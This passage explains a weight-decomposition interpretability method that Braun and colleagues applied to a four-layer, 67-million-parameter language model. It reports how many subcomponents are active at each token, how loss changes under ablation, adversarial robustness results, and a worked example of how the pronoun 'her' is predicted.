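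Without this requirement, a decomposition could also contain a separate component for every input that produces the right output for that input only. Activating only the matching component would reproduce the training data perfectly but show nothing about how the model works. The stricter rule excludes such a decomposition because components made for other inputs must not degrade the output when left on.

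Earlier versions of the method used only random combinations, and researchers had applied them to small artificial models and to one layer of GPT-2 small. Braun and colleagues decomposed a small but complete language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and a stream of 768 dimensions. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were ever used. An average of 205 were active at each token position, or 2.1% of those used. The four layers accounted for about 45, 19, 50 and 92 of them.

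The table gives the prediction loss with different subcomponents in place. The last column shows how much of the original training would produce a model with the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
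| Only subcomponents with an estimate above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with an estimate above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing everything with an estimate of 0 raises the loss by 0.23, which makes perplexity 26% higher. The small active set that remains preserves much of the model's behaviour, but the increase in loss is equivalent to losing most of the training compute. The removed weights therefore make many small contributions.

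The decomposition does worse in the adversarial test. After 20 optimisation steps, the most damaging combination found gave predictions with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the originals. After 320 steps, the divergence reached 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents severely disrupt the model. Braun and colleagues think the decomposition should be more robust than this.

They don't think it should withstand every combination, however, because of interference. Suppose 100 inactive subcomponents each add an error of 0.1 to a score and another 100 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 200 leaves the score unchanged because the errors cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises it by 10. Requiring robustness to every combination would therefore mean counting some of the 200 as used, even though none of them needs to have a function on that input. How much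 robustness to require is still an open question.

The figure of 205 counts the pieces of the weights that a position needs, which is closer to counting components than to measuring a subspace. It isn't a number of directions in the residual stream, because some subcomponents read from the stream and write to an MLP's neurons, others read from the neurons and write to the stream, and several can share a direction.

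The choice of test matters when explaining a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Braun and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction both with and without adversarial combinations.

| Test | Probability of "her" with 6 subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only these | 0.895 | 1.000 |
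| Weaken the others at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Weaken the others adversarially | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways, one that carries information about gender from "princess" and one that uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. On their own, they give the answer a higher probability than the whole model does, partly because removing everything else removes the pathways that raise the probability of other words. In the full model, the additional subcomponents help counteract those pathways.
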